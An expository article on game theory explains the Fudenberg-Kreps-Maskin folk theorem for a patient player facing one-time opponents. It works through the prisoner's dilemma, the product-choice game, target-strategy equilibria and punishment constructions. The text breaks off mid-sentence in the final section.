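# The Fudenberg-Kreps-Maskin folk theorem: what a patient player can earn against a sequence of one-time opponents

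## One patient player, many one-time opponents: the setting and the theorem

The Fudenberg-Kreps-Maskin folk theorem is a result in game theory about a player who plays forever against a sequence of one-time opponents. The usual example is a shop that serves a new customer every day. Each opponent meets her once, knows how she behaved towards everyone before him, and cares only about his own encounter. In *Repeated Games with Long-run and Short-run Players*, Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin (1990) showed which average payoffs a patient player can earn in equilibrium. These payoffs fill an interval, and anyone who knows the one-period game can compute its two ends. Economists call a family of results about repeated games "folk theorems" because game theorists knew the first of them in the 1950s, before anyone had published it.

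### The stage game

The stage game is the game that the players play in a single period. It has a finite set of actions for each player and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Reputation Effects* (Mailath 2007). Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate (C) or cheat (D, for "defect"). Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

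| | Player 2: C | Player 2: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Player 1: D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A best response is an action that maximizes a player's payoff, given what he expects the other to do. In this game D is the best response to everything, because it gives 3 rather than 2 against C, and 0 rather than −1 against D. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which each player best-responds to the other, so neither gains by changing his action alone. The prisoner's dilemma has only one, in which both cheat and get 0, although both would get 2 if they cooperated.

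Players may also randomise. "C with probability 2/3, D with probability 1/3" is a mixed action. Its support is the set of actions with positive probability, however small, so here the support contains both C and D. A player mixes willingly only if she is indifferent among all the actions in the support, since otherwise she would drop the worse ones. In a game played once, these actions must give her equal payoffs today, but in a repeated game their payoffs need only be equal once she counts the future that follows each action. The upper end of the theorem's range depends on this difference.

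### Repetition and patience

In the repeated game, the players play the stage game in periods 0, 1, 2 and so on forever, and before each period they see everyone's past actions. A strategy is a rule that assigns an action, possibly mixed, to every history. The lack of a last period matters. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma knew that they would stop after 100 rounds, both would cheat in round 100. Nothing they did in round 99 could change that, so they would cheat in round 99 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

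To compare streams of payoffs, a long-run player uses a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1: a payoff next period counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. Her average payoff is

(1 − δ) × (u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …),

where uₜ is her stage-game payoff in period t. The factor 1 − δ keeps the result in the units of the stage game, so that a player who gets 2 in every period has an average payoff of 2. A player who gets 3 once and 0 ever after has an average payoff of 3(1 − δ), which is 1.5 if δ is 1/2 and only 0.03 if δ is 0.99. "Patient" means that δ is close to 1, and the example shows what patience does: a gain in any single period hardly counts. It is often handy to split the average payoff in two, as (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the average payoff from tomorrow on. Game theorists call the second quantity the continuation payoff.

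In a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, no player can gain by changing only her own strategy. Such an equilibrium can depend on empty threats, because a player can threaten a punishment she would never carry out, as long as the threat deters everyone from testing it. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every history, including histories that would arise only if someone deviated. Mailath and Samuelson (2013) point out in *Reputations in Repeated Games* that the game remaining after any history is identical to the original infinitely repeated game. In a discounted game, strategies are subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any history, by departing from her strategy once and then returning to it.

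Before each period, all players also see a random number between 0 and 1, and they can let their play depend on it. Suppose both cooperate when the number is below one half and both cheat when it is above. Each then expects 1, a payoff that no single cell of the table gives to both. This public randomisation allows payoffs between those of pure actions. It is mostly a convenience. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that, with a single long-run player, every payoff in their range except possibly the lowest can be attained in equilibrium without it.

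### When everybody is patient

In the ordinary folk theorem, all players are long-run. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold her when she foresees what they will do and best-responds to it. No equilibrium can give her less, because she can always best-respond period by period. In the prisoner's dilemma the minmax value is 0, since an opponent who wants to hurt player 1 plays D, and her best response is also D. The players' average payoffs must also be feasible, which means that the list of them, one for each player, is a weighted average of the cells in the table.

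Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that the two-player result requires no further conditions. For any feasible pair of payoffs that gives each player strictly more than their minmax value, there is a threshold above which every δ has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly those average payoffs.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this allows many outcomes. The simplest is mutual cooperation, which the players can sustain by cooperating until someone cheats and cheating forever after that. A player who cheats first gets 3 now and 0 from then on, an average of 3(1 − δ), while a player who keeps cooperating gets 2. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when 2 ≥ 3(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3. The players can also sustain unequal payoffs. If player 1 cheats a cooperating partner two-thirds of the time and both cooperate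 the remaining third, she averages 8/3 and he averages 0. A slightly better arrangement for him gives him a positive average, which he would lose by cheating, so a patient player 1 can earn anything above 0 and below 8/3.

Cheating forever is an adequate threat in this game because the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game holds both players to their minmax values. James Friedman showed in 1971 that threatening a permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium supports any feasible payoffs that exceed the equilibrium's. In games where the minmax value is lower than every stage-game equilibrium payoff, the players need a harsher threat, but harsh punishments usually hurt the punisher too. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin proposed that each minmax the other for a fixed number of periods after any deviation, then return to the original arrangement. If anyone deviates during the punishment,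 it starts again. The punishment must be long enough to wipe out the gain from deviating but short enough that players prefer finishing it to restarting it. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) and other later papers call such schemes "stick-and-carrot."

With three or more players the theorem needs a further condition. Fudenberg and Maskin show why with a small game in which three players each pick one of two actions. If all three match, each gets 1, and otherwise each gets 0. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by picking different actions, so everyone's minmax value is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the players less than 1/4. Whatever mixed actions the three use, at least two of them give the same action a probability of one half or more. The remaining player can choose that action too and get 1 with probability at least 1/4. Let w be the lowest payoff that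 subgame-perfect equilibria can give. Some player can always deviate and secure at least (1 − δ)/4 today plus δw from the future, so w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4.

In that game, all three players always receive the same payoff, so nobody can reward the two punishers without also rewarding their target. The full-dimension condition rules this out by requiring the set of feasible payoffs above the minmax values to have as many dimensions as there are players. One player's payoff can then change while another's stays the same, so the punishers can later receive a small permanent bonus for carrying out the punishment. Wen avoided the need for this condition in 1994 by redefining the lower bound on payoffs, according to *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (2014).

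Fudenberg and Maskin also asked what happens when players see each other's moves but not the probabilities used to choose them. A punisher who is supposed to mix could then favour whichever action gives her the highest payoff without being detected. They showed that the theorem still holds, because the players can adjust later rewards to make a punisher indifferent among the actions she is meant to mix. They need these adjustments only in punishments, which do not happen in equilibrium. With one-time opponents, mixing may be necessary even when no one is being punished, and then the adjustments reduce what the patient player can earn.

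### What changes when the opponents play only once

A sequence of short-run players now takes the place of player 2. Each plays for one period, has seen past play, and maximises his payoff in that period alone. Later rewards and punishments cannot affect him, so in equilibrium he plays a best response to what he expects player 1 to do in that period.

In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, cheating is a short-run player's best response to anything player 1 does, so he cheats after every history. Cooperating would therefore give player 1 −1 today instead of the 0 she gets from cheating, and it wouldn't improve her future payoffs, because later opponents will cheat however she has behaved. So she also cheats in every period, and her only equilibrium payoff is 0 for every δ. If her opponent were patient too, she could get anything up to 8/3.

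Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin opened their paper by observing that the order of moves can change this result. Letting the short-run player move second does not help, because after seeing what player 1 has done, he still gets a higher payoff from D, 3 instead of 2 if she cooperated and 0 instead of −1 if she cheated. But suppose he moves first and she replies within the same period, and the players use the following strategies. As long as nobody has cheated, he cooperates, and she answers C with C and D with D. Once anybody has cheated, everyone plays D forever.

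He cooperates because he gets 2 if they both cooperate and 0 if he cheats and she immediately cheats back. Her threat to cheat back is credible because, once he has played D, playing D gives her 0 while C would give her −1, and cooperation is over either way.

Whether she cooperates depends on her patience. After he has cooperated, she can cheat and get 3 now but 0 in every later period, for an average of 3(1 − δ). If she cooperates, she gets 2 in every period. She does at least as well by cooperating when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as in the game between two patient players.

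The strategies must also form an equilibrium after a breakdown, and they do. Each short-run player then expects the patient player to choose D whatever he does, so he plays D and gets 0 rather than the −1 he would get from C. The patient player has no future cooperation to protect, so she plays her stage-game best response, which is also D.

So the same table of payoffs supports permanent cooperation or rules it out, depending on who moves first. The order matters because it determines how quickly player 1 can respond. Future opponents can discipline her because she will still be there to meet them, but a short-run player can be disciplined only within his own period.

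When the short-run player moves first, the repeated game has one equilibrium worth 2 to player 1 and another, in which everyone always cheats, worth 0. If the players use a public random draw before the first period to choose between the two, her expected payoff can be any number between 0 and 2. The general theorem likewise gives a highest and a lowest equilibrium payoff, and every payoff between them is also possible.

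### The theorem

The theorem covers any finite stage game in which the two players move simultaneously. Let a be an action of player 1, α a mixed action of player 1, β a mixed action of player 2, and u₁(a, β) player 1's expected payoff when she plays a against β. A mixed action β is a best response to α if every action in the support of β is a best response to α. Let R be the set of all β that are best responses to at least one α, pure or mixed. A short-run player never plays a β outside R. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (Li and Pei, 2021) gives a compact modern version of the two formulas.

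The lowest payoff is

v-low = min over β in R of [ max over a of u₁(a, β) ].

Consider each reply β that is a best response to some α player 1 might play, and the most that player 1 could get against that β. The smallest of these maximum payoffs is v-low. The ordinary minmax value is defined the same way, except that β can be any reply, so v-low is never below it. It can be well above it, because a one-time opponent will not hurt himself in order to hurt player 1. The α that makes β a best response need not be what player 1 would like to play against β.

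The highest payoff is

v-high = max over (α, β), with β a best response to α, of [ min over a in the support of α of u₁(a, β) ].

In each pair of mixed actions where player 2 best-responds, player 1 has a lowest payoff against β among the actions she plays with positive probability. The largest of these lowest payoffs is v-high, written v* in the 1990 paper.

In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, player 2's only best response is D, so R contains only D. Player 1 can get at most 0 against D, so v-low is 0. For v-high, she can play D for certain, which gives her 0, or put some probability on C, in which case her worst action gives her −1. The maximum is 0, so v-high equals v-low and the range is a single point.

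Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin proved their theorem for games with one long-run player, where everyone knows all the payoffs and sees all past actions, but not the probabilities players used to choose them. For every payoff from v-low to v-high, inclusive, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives player 1 exactly that average payoff, provided δ is close enough to 1. No Nash equilibrium gives her less than v-low or more than v-high, whatever δ is. If she is impatient, she may be able to earn only some of the payoffs in this range.

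The lower bound holds because she can best-respond in every period to a reply that must lie in R. The upper bound holds because she must be willing to play even the worst action in her support. The range is never empty, since it contains her payoff from any Nash equilibrium of the stage game. In such an equilibrium, every action in her support gives her the same payoff, which is the best she can get against a reply in R. The theorem has no dimension condition because, with a single long-run player, the payoffs are points on a line and no other long-run players have to be rewarded for punishing.

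The formula for v-high counts a mixed profile at the payoff of the worst action in player 1's support, and paraphrases of the theorem tend to get this wrong. In one loose version, player 1 can earn any payoff from profiles with "individually rational supports", which suggests a weaker test, that each action in her support only has to pay at least v-low. Suppose v-low is 0 and player 2 gives the reply player 1 likes best only if player 1 mixes equally between two actions, which pay her 5 and 1 against that reply. Both payoffs are above v-low and their average is 3, but the profile counts for 1 in the formula because later opponents see only the action she took. If they could also inspect her randomising device and confirm that she had mixed equally, the right figure would be 3. The 1990 paper treats that case separately.

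Another short version omits the upper limit on payoffs. In the lecture slides *Reputation*, Manea (2016) states that any payoff above the floor is sustainable for high δ. Read literally, that would mean player 1 could earn a positive payoff in the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, where she can get only 0.

### Where the theorem came from

Fudenberg was at MIT, Kreps at Stanford and Maskin at Harvard when they wrote the paper. The *Review of Economic Studies* received a first version in January 1988 and published the final one in October 1990, and some authors cite the result as 1988. Economists had been using the idea in particular settings for decades. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin trace it to Simon's *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). Simon asked when a worker and an employer would rationally prefer an employment contract to a sales contract, and what limits they would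 set on the employer's authority. Kreps later restated Simon's analysis using modern game theory.

The other forerunners dealt with manufacturers. In 1980 Philip Dybvig and Chester Spatt circulated a paper on whether it pays to maintain a reputation. Shapiro (1980), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality and Seller Reputation*, a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, studied sellers whose customers cannot judge quality before buying. In the published version, Shapiro (1982) argued that reputation keeps quality from collapsing, but imperfectly, because it rewards a good product only after a delay. These papers studied particular markets. Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin wrote that they knew of no general analysis in the style of the folk theorem, and they set out to supply one.

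### Commitment types and Stackelberg payoffs

Everything so far assumes complete information, meaning that all the players know player 1's payoffs and know that she acts on them. Reputation models relax this by letting the short-run players assign some probability, perhaps tiny, to her being a commitment type, a version of player 1 who follows a fixed rule whatever the payoffs. The rule can be elaborate, such as copying the previous opponent's move, but most of the literature uses what Mailath and Samuelson call simple types, who play the same action, pure or mixed, in every period regardless of history. The normal type of player 1 has the ordinary payoffs and maximises them.

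Which type would the normal player most like her opponents to take her for? The usual yardstick is a thought experiment in which she announces an action and is bound by it, and player 2 then chooses. The most she can get by committing to a pure action is her pure Stackelberg payoff:

max over a of [ min over β, with β a best response to a, of u₁(a, β) ].

The inner minimum means that, if player 2 is indifferent between several replies, player 1 assumes he will choose the one that is worst for her. The mixed Stackelberg payoff is the same quantity when she may commit to any mixed action α instead of only a pure action a. Both payoffs are named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed leaders and followers of this kind in 1934. A pure action is a special case of a mixed one, so the mixed payoff is at least as large as the pure one, and Mailath notes that a player would typically prefer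 a mixed commitment. Often she can get as close as she likes to the mixed payoff but not reach it, because she has to make player 2 slightly prefer the reply she wants.

Li and Pei observe that the pure Stackelberg payoff can never exceed v-high. If player 1 plays a pure action, her support has one member, and the worst action in it is the one she plays. The mixed Stackelberg payoff can exceed v-high because commitment removes the need to keep her indifferent. In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, both Stackelberg payoffs are 0 because player 2 cheats whatever player 1 announces.

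The theorem allows every payoff from v-low to v-high, so it does not predict which one player 1 will earn, and Fudenberg, Kreps and Maskin did not try to single one out as the solution. It is useful as a benchmark for identifying the effect of a commitment type. If adding such a type rules out payoffs in this complete-information range or makes payoffs outside it possible, the change is due to that type.

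## A firm that chooses quality: any payoff from 1 to 2

In the simultaneous prisoner's dilemma, a one-time opponent cheats no matter what he expects the patient player to do, so the patient player gains nothing by behaving well. Customers, by contrast, will usually pay for quality if they expect to get it. The product-choice game, a standard example in the literature on reputation, has such customers, and a patient firm in this game can earn any payoff from 1 to 2.

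### The game and its range

The long-run player is now a firm, which chooses high effort (H) or low effort (L). The short-run player is a customer, who buys either a high-priced product (h) or a low-priced one (l). They choose at the same time, so the customer is like someone who orders from a menu without knowing how much care the kitchen will take. Afterwards everybody, including every later customer, sees what the firm did. Mailath gives the game these payoffs, with the firm's listed first:

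| | Customer: h | Customer: l |
|---|---|---|
| Firm: H | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Firm: L | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Effort costs the firm 1 whichever product the customer buys, so in a single period the firm does better with L. A sale of h is worth 2 more to it than a sale of l. The customer's best choice depends on the probability p with which he expects the firm to play H. Buying h gives him an expected payoff of 3p, and buying l gives him 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. He therefore prefers h when p is above 1/2, prefers l when p is below 1/2, and is indifferent when p is exactly 1/2.

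The only Nash equilibrium of the stage game is Ll, which pays each side 1. Both would prefer Hh, which pays the firm 2 and the customer 3. The customer's best reply to H is h, so the only obstacle is the firm's temptation to save on effort by choosing L.

The firm's v-low is 1, which it already gets in the static equilibrium. A customer who expects H with probability 1/2 is indifferent among his actions, so every reply, pure or mixed, is a best response to that belief and belongs to the set R. If he buys h with probability q, the firm's best answer is L, which gives it 1 + 2q. This is smallest when q is 0, where it equals 1.

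For v-high, a customer buys h with positive probability q only if the firm plays H with probability at least 1/2. H is then in the firm's support and gives the firm 2q, which is at most 2. If the customer never buys h, the firm gets at most 1. The firm gets exactly 2 if it plays H for certain and the customer buys h, so v-high is 2. Li and Pei point out that in this game the top of the range equals the pure Stackelberg payoff.

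A patient customer would let the firm earn more. Mailath (2023) makes this comparison in *Modeling Strategic Behavior*, using slightly different payoffs for the firm. With the payoffs above, the limit would rise from 2 to 2⅔. The firm would shirk on a trusting customer two-thirds of the time and work for him one-third of the time, which gives him an average of 1, his minmax value. If he averaged slightly more than 1, he would lose by walking away. A one-time customer never knowingly accepts Lh, because it gives him 0 on the only day he cares about, while l would give him 1.

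### Trust until the first lapse

The firm can earn the full 2 under a grim trigger, also called reversion to the static equilibrium. It plays H and customers buy h as long as it has never played L. Once it has played L, it plays L and customers buy l forever.

If the firm works in every period, it averages 2. If it shirks today, it gets 3 now and 1 in every later period. Working is at least as good when

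2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ, or δ ≥ 1/2.

Shirking raises the firm's payoff by 1 today and lowers it by 1 in every later period. Discounted to today, the later losses total δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 1/2.

The customers follow the arrangement without any threat of punishment. While the firm's record is clean, each expects H and so wants h, and after a lapse each expects L and so wants l. If a customer buys the wrong product anyway, everyone ignores it. After a lapse the firm can't win back trust, so it has no reason to make an effort. The arrangement is therefore an equilibrium after every history.

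The model can also apply when customers come back to the same shop, as they often do. Mailath shows this with a seller who faces a large crowd of small customers and can see only how many units he has sold. No single customer can affect that number, so none can reward or punish the seller by changing his own purchases. Each therefore buys whatever suits him today, as a one-time customer would.

In that example the seller also sets a price. A unit costs him 2 to make well and 1 to make badly. Customers who trust him buy 10 − p units at price p, and customers who expect poor quality buy 4 − p. If they trust him, his best price is 6, at which he sells 4 units for a profit of 16. If he secretly makes those units badly, he earns 20 that day, but from then on customers expect poor quality and he can earn only 2.25 a day. He does at least as well by staying honest when 16 ≥ 20(1 − δ) + 2.25δ, or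 δ is at least 16/71 (about 0.23). This seller needs much less patience than the firm in the table because cheating gains him 4 once and then loses him 13.75 a day.

### Payoffs in between

The equilibria so far give the firm a payoff of 1 or 2. A public random draw between them before the first period can give the firm any expected payoff from 1 to 2, depending on the probabilities. For example, selecting the grim-trigger equilibrium with probability 1/2 and permanent Ll otherwise gives 1.5. When δ is at least 1/2, both are equilibria, so drawing between them is also an equilibrium.

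The timing of the draw affects how patient the firm must be. Suppose instead that the players make a fresh draw each period, playing Hh with probability q and Ll otherwise, and that they play Ll forever if the firm plays L when it should have played H. The firm again averages 1 + q. But when it is supposed to play H, the future it stands to lose is worth only q per period more than Ll, so H is worthwhile only if δq ≥ 1 − δ. A payoff of 1.5 requires δ ≥ 2/3, and a payoff of 1.1 requires δ ≥ 10/11. Lower payoffs require more patience because the firm has less to lose by deviating. With a single draw at the start, the firm either stands to lose the full 1 per period or is never supposed to play H.

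Mailath states that pure-strategy equilibria give the firm the entire interval from 1 to 2 once δ is at least 1/2. This is true with a public draw, but without one the interval has gaps until δ reaches 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, a firm that starts with L gets 1 today and at most 2 from tomorrow on, an average of at most 1.6. A firm that starts with H needs a continuation payoff of at least 1⅔ to make up for the effort, so its average is at least 1.8. No pure-strategy equilibrium without a draw therefore pays between 1.6 and 1.8. As the firm becomes more patient, the lower bound on the payoff from starting with H falls and the upper bound on the payoff from starting with L rises, until they meet at δ = 2/3.

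### Keeping a record instead of drawing lots

A patient firm thus doesn't need the lottery in this game, and Fudenberg and colleagues gave a method that works in every game with one long-run player, for every payoff above v-low. Customers track how much the firm has earned and compare it with what a firm on course for the intended payoff would have earned by then. The firm gets a good period if it is behind and a poor one if it is ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues called the result a target strategy equilibrium and thought its form had intuitive appeal in its own right.

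It is easiest to follow if we subtract 1 from all the firm's payoffs, so that the static equilibrium is worth 0. The firm then gets 1 from Hh, 2 from Lh, 0 from Ll and −1 from Hl. Let v be the target average payoff on this scale, so a target of 1.5 in the original units means v = 0.5.

A payoff of u in period t adds (1 − δ)δᵗu to the firm's average payoff. If it earned exactly v in every period, it would have accumulated

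rₜ = (1 − δᵗ)v

by the start of period t. This is the normal course. At the start of each period, customers check whether the firm's record is below the normal course for the end of that period, rₜ₊₁. If it is, the players play Hh. Otherwise they play Ll. With δ = 0.9 and a target of 0.5, the first four periods go like this:

| Period | Record at start | Normal course at end | Play | Record at end |
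|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.050 | Hh | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.095 | Ll | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.136 | Hh | 0.181 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 0.172 | Ll | 0.181 |

Good and poor periods keep alternating until period 12. Alternating forever would be worth about 0.526, which is slightly too much, because the good period always comes first. The excess builds up, and by period 12 the firm is still ahead after one poor period, so it gets a second in a row.

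The record ends up at exactly 0.5 because it is caught between two limits. It never falls behind the normal course, since a good period adds at least as much as the normal course does, and a poor period comes only when the firm is already far enough ahead. It also never passes 0.5. A poor period adds nothing. A good period starts with the record below rₜ₊₁, and even if the firm shirks, it adds at most 2(1 − δ)δᵗ. That cannot carry the record past v as long as

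2(1 − δ) ≤ δv.

For a target of 0.5, this means δ ≥ 0.8. The normal course approaches 0.5 over time, so the record must approach it too.

If the firm shirks in period 0, when the customer has bought h, it earns 2 instead of 1 and its record rises to 0.2. The normal course doesn't exceed 0.2 until the end of period 4, so customers buy l in periods 1, 2 and 3 and return to h in period 4. The firm gets some of its income early and must wait for the rest, but its total is still 0.5.

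The firm would also end up with 0.5 if it shirked in every period, so it works only because shirking is no better. This is a weaker incentive than the grim trigger provides. In this game, one could strengthen it by keeping the same sequence of good and poor periods and threatening permanent Ll after any lapse. With δ = 0.9, the firm would then strictly prefer to work whenever it is supposed to. The gentler scheme is useful in games where the patient player has to randomise, because the record automatically evens out the lucky and unlucky results of her randomisation.

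Over-delivering is worse than useless. Suppose the firm plays H in period 1, when the customer has bought l. It earns −1, which takes 0.09 off its accumulated payoff and leaves it with 0.01. If customers made up the whole shortfall later, the firm would lose nothing by such gestures. They do not. After each period they raise the record to the normal course if it has fallen below it:

new record = the larger of (old record + what this period added) and rₜ₊₁.

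The firm's record after period 1 is therefore 0.095, although it has accumulated only 0.01. Customers then bring the record to 0.5 as usual, but the firm never recovers the 0.085 difference, so it ends with 0.415, or 1.415 in the original units.

This levelled-up record also makes the equilibrium subgame perfect. Consider a target of 2, so that v is 1, again with δ = 0.9. The firm shirks in period 0 and brings its total to 0.2, which puts it ahead. In period 1 the customer buys l, but the firm plays H, which reduces the total to 0.11. Permanent Hh from then on would add 0.81 and take the firm only to 0.92. If customers went by the true total, the firm would always be behind and they would keep buying h. The firm could then shirk in period 2 and still be behind, so the next customer would still buy h. The firm would have no reason to work, and the strategies would stop being an equilibrium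 at that point.

The levelled-up record is 0.19 instead. This leaves exactly 0.81 to earn, which permanent Hh provides. If the firm shirks in period 2, its record rises to 0.352. That is above the normal course of 0.344 for the end of period 3, so the next customer buys l.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1991) proved in *On the Dispensability of Public Randomization in Discounted Repeated Games* that, under the full-dimension condition, public draws are also unnecessary when all the players are patient. They replace a lottery over combinations of actions with a fixed schedule, using a bookkeeping rule due to Sorin. Each combination has a target share of the total discounted weight, and in each period the players use the combination that is furthest short of its target. The shortfalls always add up to the weight of the remaining periods. With m combinations, the largest shortfall is at least 1/m of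 that weight, so it is large enough to cover the next period whenever 1 − δ is no more than 1/m.

Such a schedule can still fail if it contains a stretch so long and bad for one player that they would rather quit and take the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin avoid this by building the schedule from short cycles whose payoffs are all close to the intended ones. The schedule must also give exactly the intended payoffs, because an approximate reward would not keep a mixing punisher indifferent.

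The result does not hold in every repeated game. *The use of public randomization in discounted repeated games* (2010) gives an example in which, however patient the players are, the set of equilibrium payoffs without public draws is not convex, so some payoffs between two equilibrium payoffs cannot be achieved in equilibrium. In that example, greater patience can even eliminate some pure-strategy equilibrium payoffs.

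### What a public promise would be worth

The firm gets 2 from Hh, but the customer would buy h even if he were much less sure of high effort. If the firm could publicly commit to playing H with probability 0.51 and L with probability 0.49, the customer would still strictly prefer h, and the firm would get 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49. Mailath and Samuelson use a more cautious mixture, H with probability 2/3, which would give the firm 2⅓.

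As the probability of H falls towards 1/2, the firm's payoff rises towards 2.5, its mixed Stackelberg payoff. It can't quite reach 2.5, because at exactly 1/2 the customer is indifferent, and if he bought l the firm would average only 0.5.

In the repeated game with complete information, if customers cannot see how the firm randomises, the firm cannot earn more than v-high, which is 2, because a firm that mixes must be willing to play H, the action that earns less today. If customers could inspect its randomising device, a patient firm could earn 2.5.

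### Two meanings of "reputation"

The firm in the grim-trigger equilibrium can naturally be described as having a reputation for high effort, which it keeps by working and would lose by shirking once. Mailath and Samuelson call this the interpretive approach to reputation. The word "reputation" here describes an equilibrium already selected and adds nothing to the formal analysis.

When people talk about reputation in everyday life, they usually also take past conduct as a sign of what to expect. Mailath and Samuelson give the example of a watch for sale. Buyers are wary if the seller is a stranger on a subway platform and more confident if he is an established jeweller. By the same reasoning, people would expect a firm that kept playing H to win over doubtful customers eventually, even if it had some unprofitable periods first.

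Nothing in the complete-information game makes this happen. Even after the firm has played H a hundred times in a row, permanent Ll is still an equilibrium of the remaining game. Customers who expect L have no reason to change their minds, because they already know the firm's payoffs and learn nothing about it from its past play. Under the target strategies, customers do not trust the firm more for its past effort, even in equilibrium. A customer buys l right after the firm has worked hard for a good price, and a firm that has shirked on every trusting customer will find another one as soon as its record falls behind.

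The other approach, which Mailath and Samuelson call the adverse selection approach, adds a small chance that the firm is a commitment type, here one that always plays H. Each period of high effort is then evidence about the firm's type, which customers who reason correctly must take into account. Reputation in this sense restricts which equilibria are possible, and Mailath notes that a patient firm with ordinary payoffs can no longer earn much less than 2.

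## A player who must help to punish herself: the lowest payoff

In the product-choice game, the firm's lowest payoff equals its static equilibrium payoff, so customers can hold it there by expecting low effort forever. In other games, v-low is below every static equilibrium payoff. A patient player can then end up at v-low only if she helps to punish herself, and she will do that only if it earns her something later.

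### A reply she has to provoke

Fudenberg and colleagues introduce v-low with a game in which player 1 chooses between U and D, and player 2 chooses among L, M and R. Here player 1's actions are the columns, and her payoff still comes first in each cell:

| | Player 1: U | Player 1: D |
|---|---|---|
| Player 2: L | 0, 2 | −1, 2 |
| Player 2: M | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Player 2: R | −2, −1 | −2, −1 |

U gives player 1 1 more than D if her opponent plays L or M, and both give her the same payoff if he plays R. He never plays R, because it gives him −1 while L gives him 2 whatever she does. The only static equilibrium is therefore UM, which gives her 2 and him 3.

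His choice between L and M depends on the probability p with which he expects D. L always gives him 2, and M gives him 3(1 − p) + p, or 3 − 2p. He prefers M when p is below 1/2, prefers L when p is above 1/2, and is indifferent at 1/2. The set R of his possible replies (not to be confused with his action R) therefore contains L, M and every mixture of the two. If he plays M with probability q and L otherwise, her best answer is U, which gives her 2q. This is smallest when q is 0, so v-low is 0. No cell gives her more than 2, so her range runs from 0 to 2.

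A patient opponent could threaten to play R, which would hold her to −2, her ordinary minmax value. But a one-time opponent would lose 3 by playing R instead of L, and any benefit from disciplining her would go to other people.

L is a best response for her opponent only if she plays D at least half the time, but against L, D gives her −1 and U would give her 0. If she mixes equally, she averages −1/2 in each period of punishment, which is less than v-low. This is because v-low is defined as if she could answer L with U and get 0, but an opponent who was certain she would play U would play M instead of L.

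### Why she cannot get less

In any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and for any δ, player 1 can work out after each history the mixed action β that her current opponent will use, because she knows the equilibrium strategies and has seen the same past. She does not need to know which action his randomisation will select. He is best-responding to what he expects from her, so β belongs to R. By the definition of v-low, at least one of her actions gives her v-low or more against β.

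Suppose she plays such an action in every period. Whatever history this leads to, each opponent's reply belongs to R, so she gets at least v-low in every period and therefore on average. Her equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so it also gives her at least v-low. In the game above, the alternative strategy is to play U in every period.

Fudenberg and colleagues state this bound for every Nash equilibrium, which is slightly too strong. Suppose player 1 always plays D and her opponents always play L, but if she ever plays U, all later opponents will play R. Always playing D gives her −1. Switching to U would give her 0 today and −2 in every later period, an average of −2δ, so she keeps playing D if δ is at least 1/2. Each opponent's L is a best response to D. The opponents never have to carry out their threat, and Nash equilibrium doesn't require that they would be willing to, so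 she ends up below v-low. Subgame perfection rules this out, because an opponent who was supposed to play R would play something else. Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Equilibrium Payoffs with Long-Run and Short-Run Players and Imperfect Public Information*, use the same v-low but consider only strategies that form a Nash equilibrium after every public history, which excludes such threats.

### An equilibrium that holds her to the floor

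The following equilibrium gives player 1 exactly 0. In the punishment phase she plays U and D with probability 1/2 each, and her opponent plays L. After U, the punishment continues. After D, a public draw ends it with probability

(1 − δ)/(2δ),

and from then on everyone plays the static equilibrium UM, which is worth 2 to her. When δ is 0.9, this probability is 1/18.

She is willing to mix because both actions are worth 0 to her:

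| Her action | Today's part | Part from tomorrow on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.1 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.9 × (1/18 × 2 + 17/18 × 0) = 0.1 | 0 |

Her opponent is indifferent between L and M when she mixes equally, so he is willing to play L. If she played D more often, he would strictly prefer L.

In each period, the punishment ends with probability 1/2 × 1/18, or 1/36, so it lasts 36 periods on average. At δ = 0.99, it lasts an average of 396 periods. A more patient player is punished for longer because each period carries less weight, but the punishment still accounts for four-fifths of the total discounted weight on average. Her average payoff is −1/2 during the punishment and 2 afterward, so her overall discounted average is 0.

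This works only if she is patient enough that δ is at least 1/3, because the probability of release cannot exceed 1. Below that, playing D lowers her payoff today by 1 − δ and can never raise her later payoff by more than 2δ, so she always plays U, opponents always play M, and her only equilibrium payoff is 2. Her impatience protects her because nobody can induce her to help punish herself.

Fudenberg and colleagues use the same construction for any stage game in which v-low is below the static equilibrium payoffs. Let β be the reply that holds player 1 to v-low, and let e be her payoff in a static equilibrium. During the punishment her opponent plays β, and she plays an action, possibly mixed, to which β is a best response. If she takes action a, the players move to the static equilibrium with probability

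p(a) = (1 − δ)(v-low − u₁(a, β)) / [δ(e − v-low)].

The numerator is what a costs her today compared with her best answer to β. The denominator is what she gains, discounted by one period, if the punishment ends. The probability is never negative, because no action gives her more than v-low against β, and it is below 1 if she is patient enough. Her total from action a is

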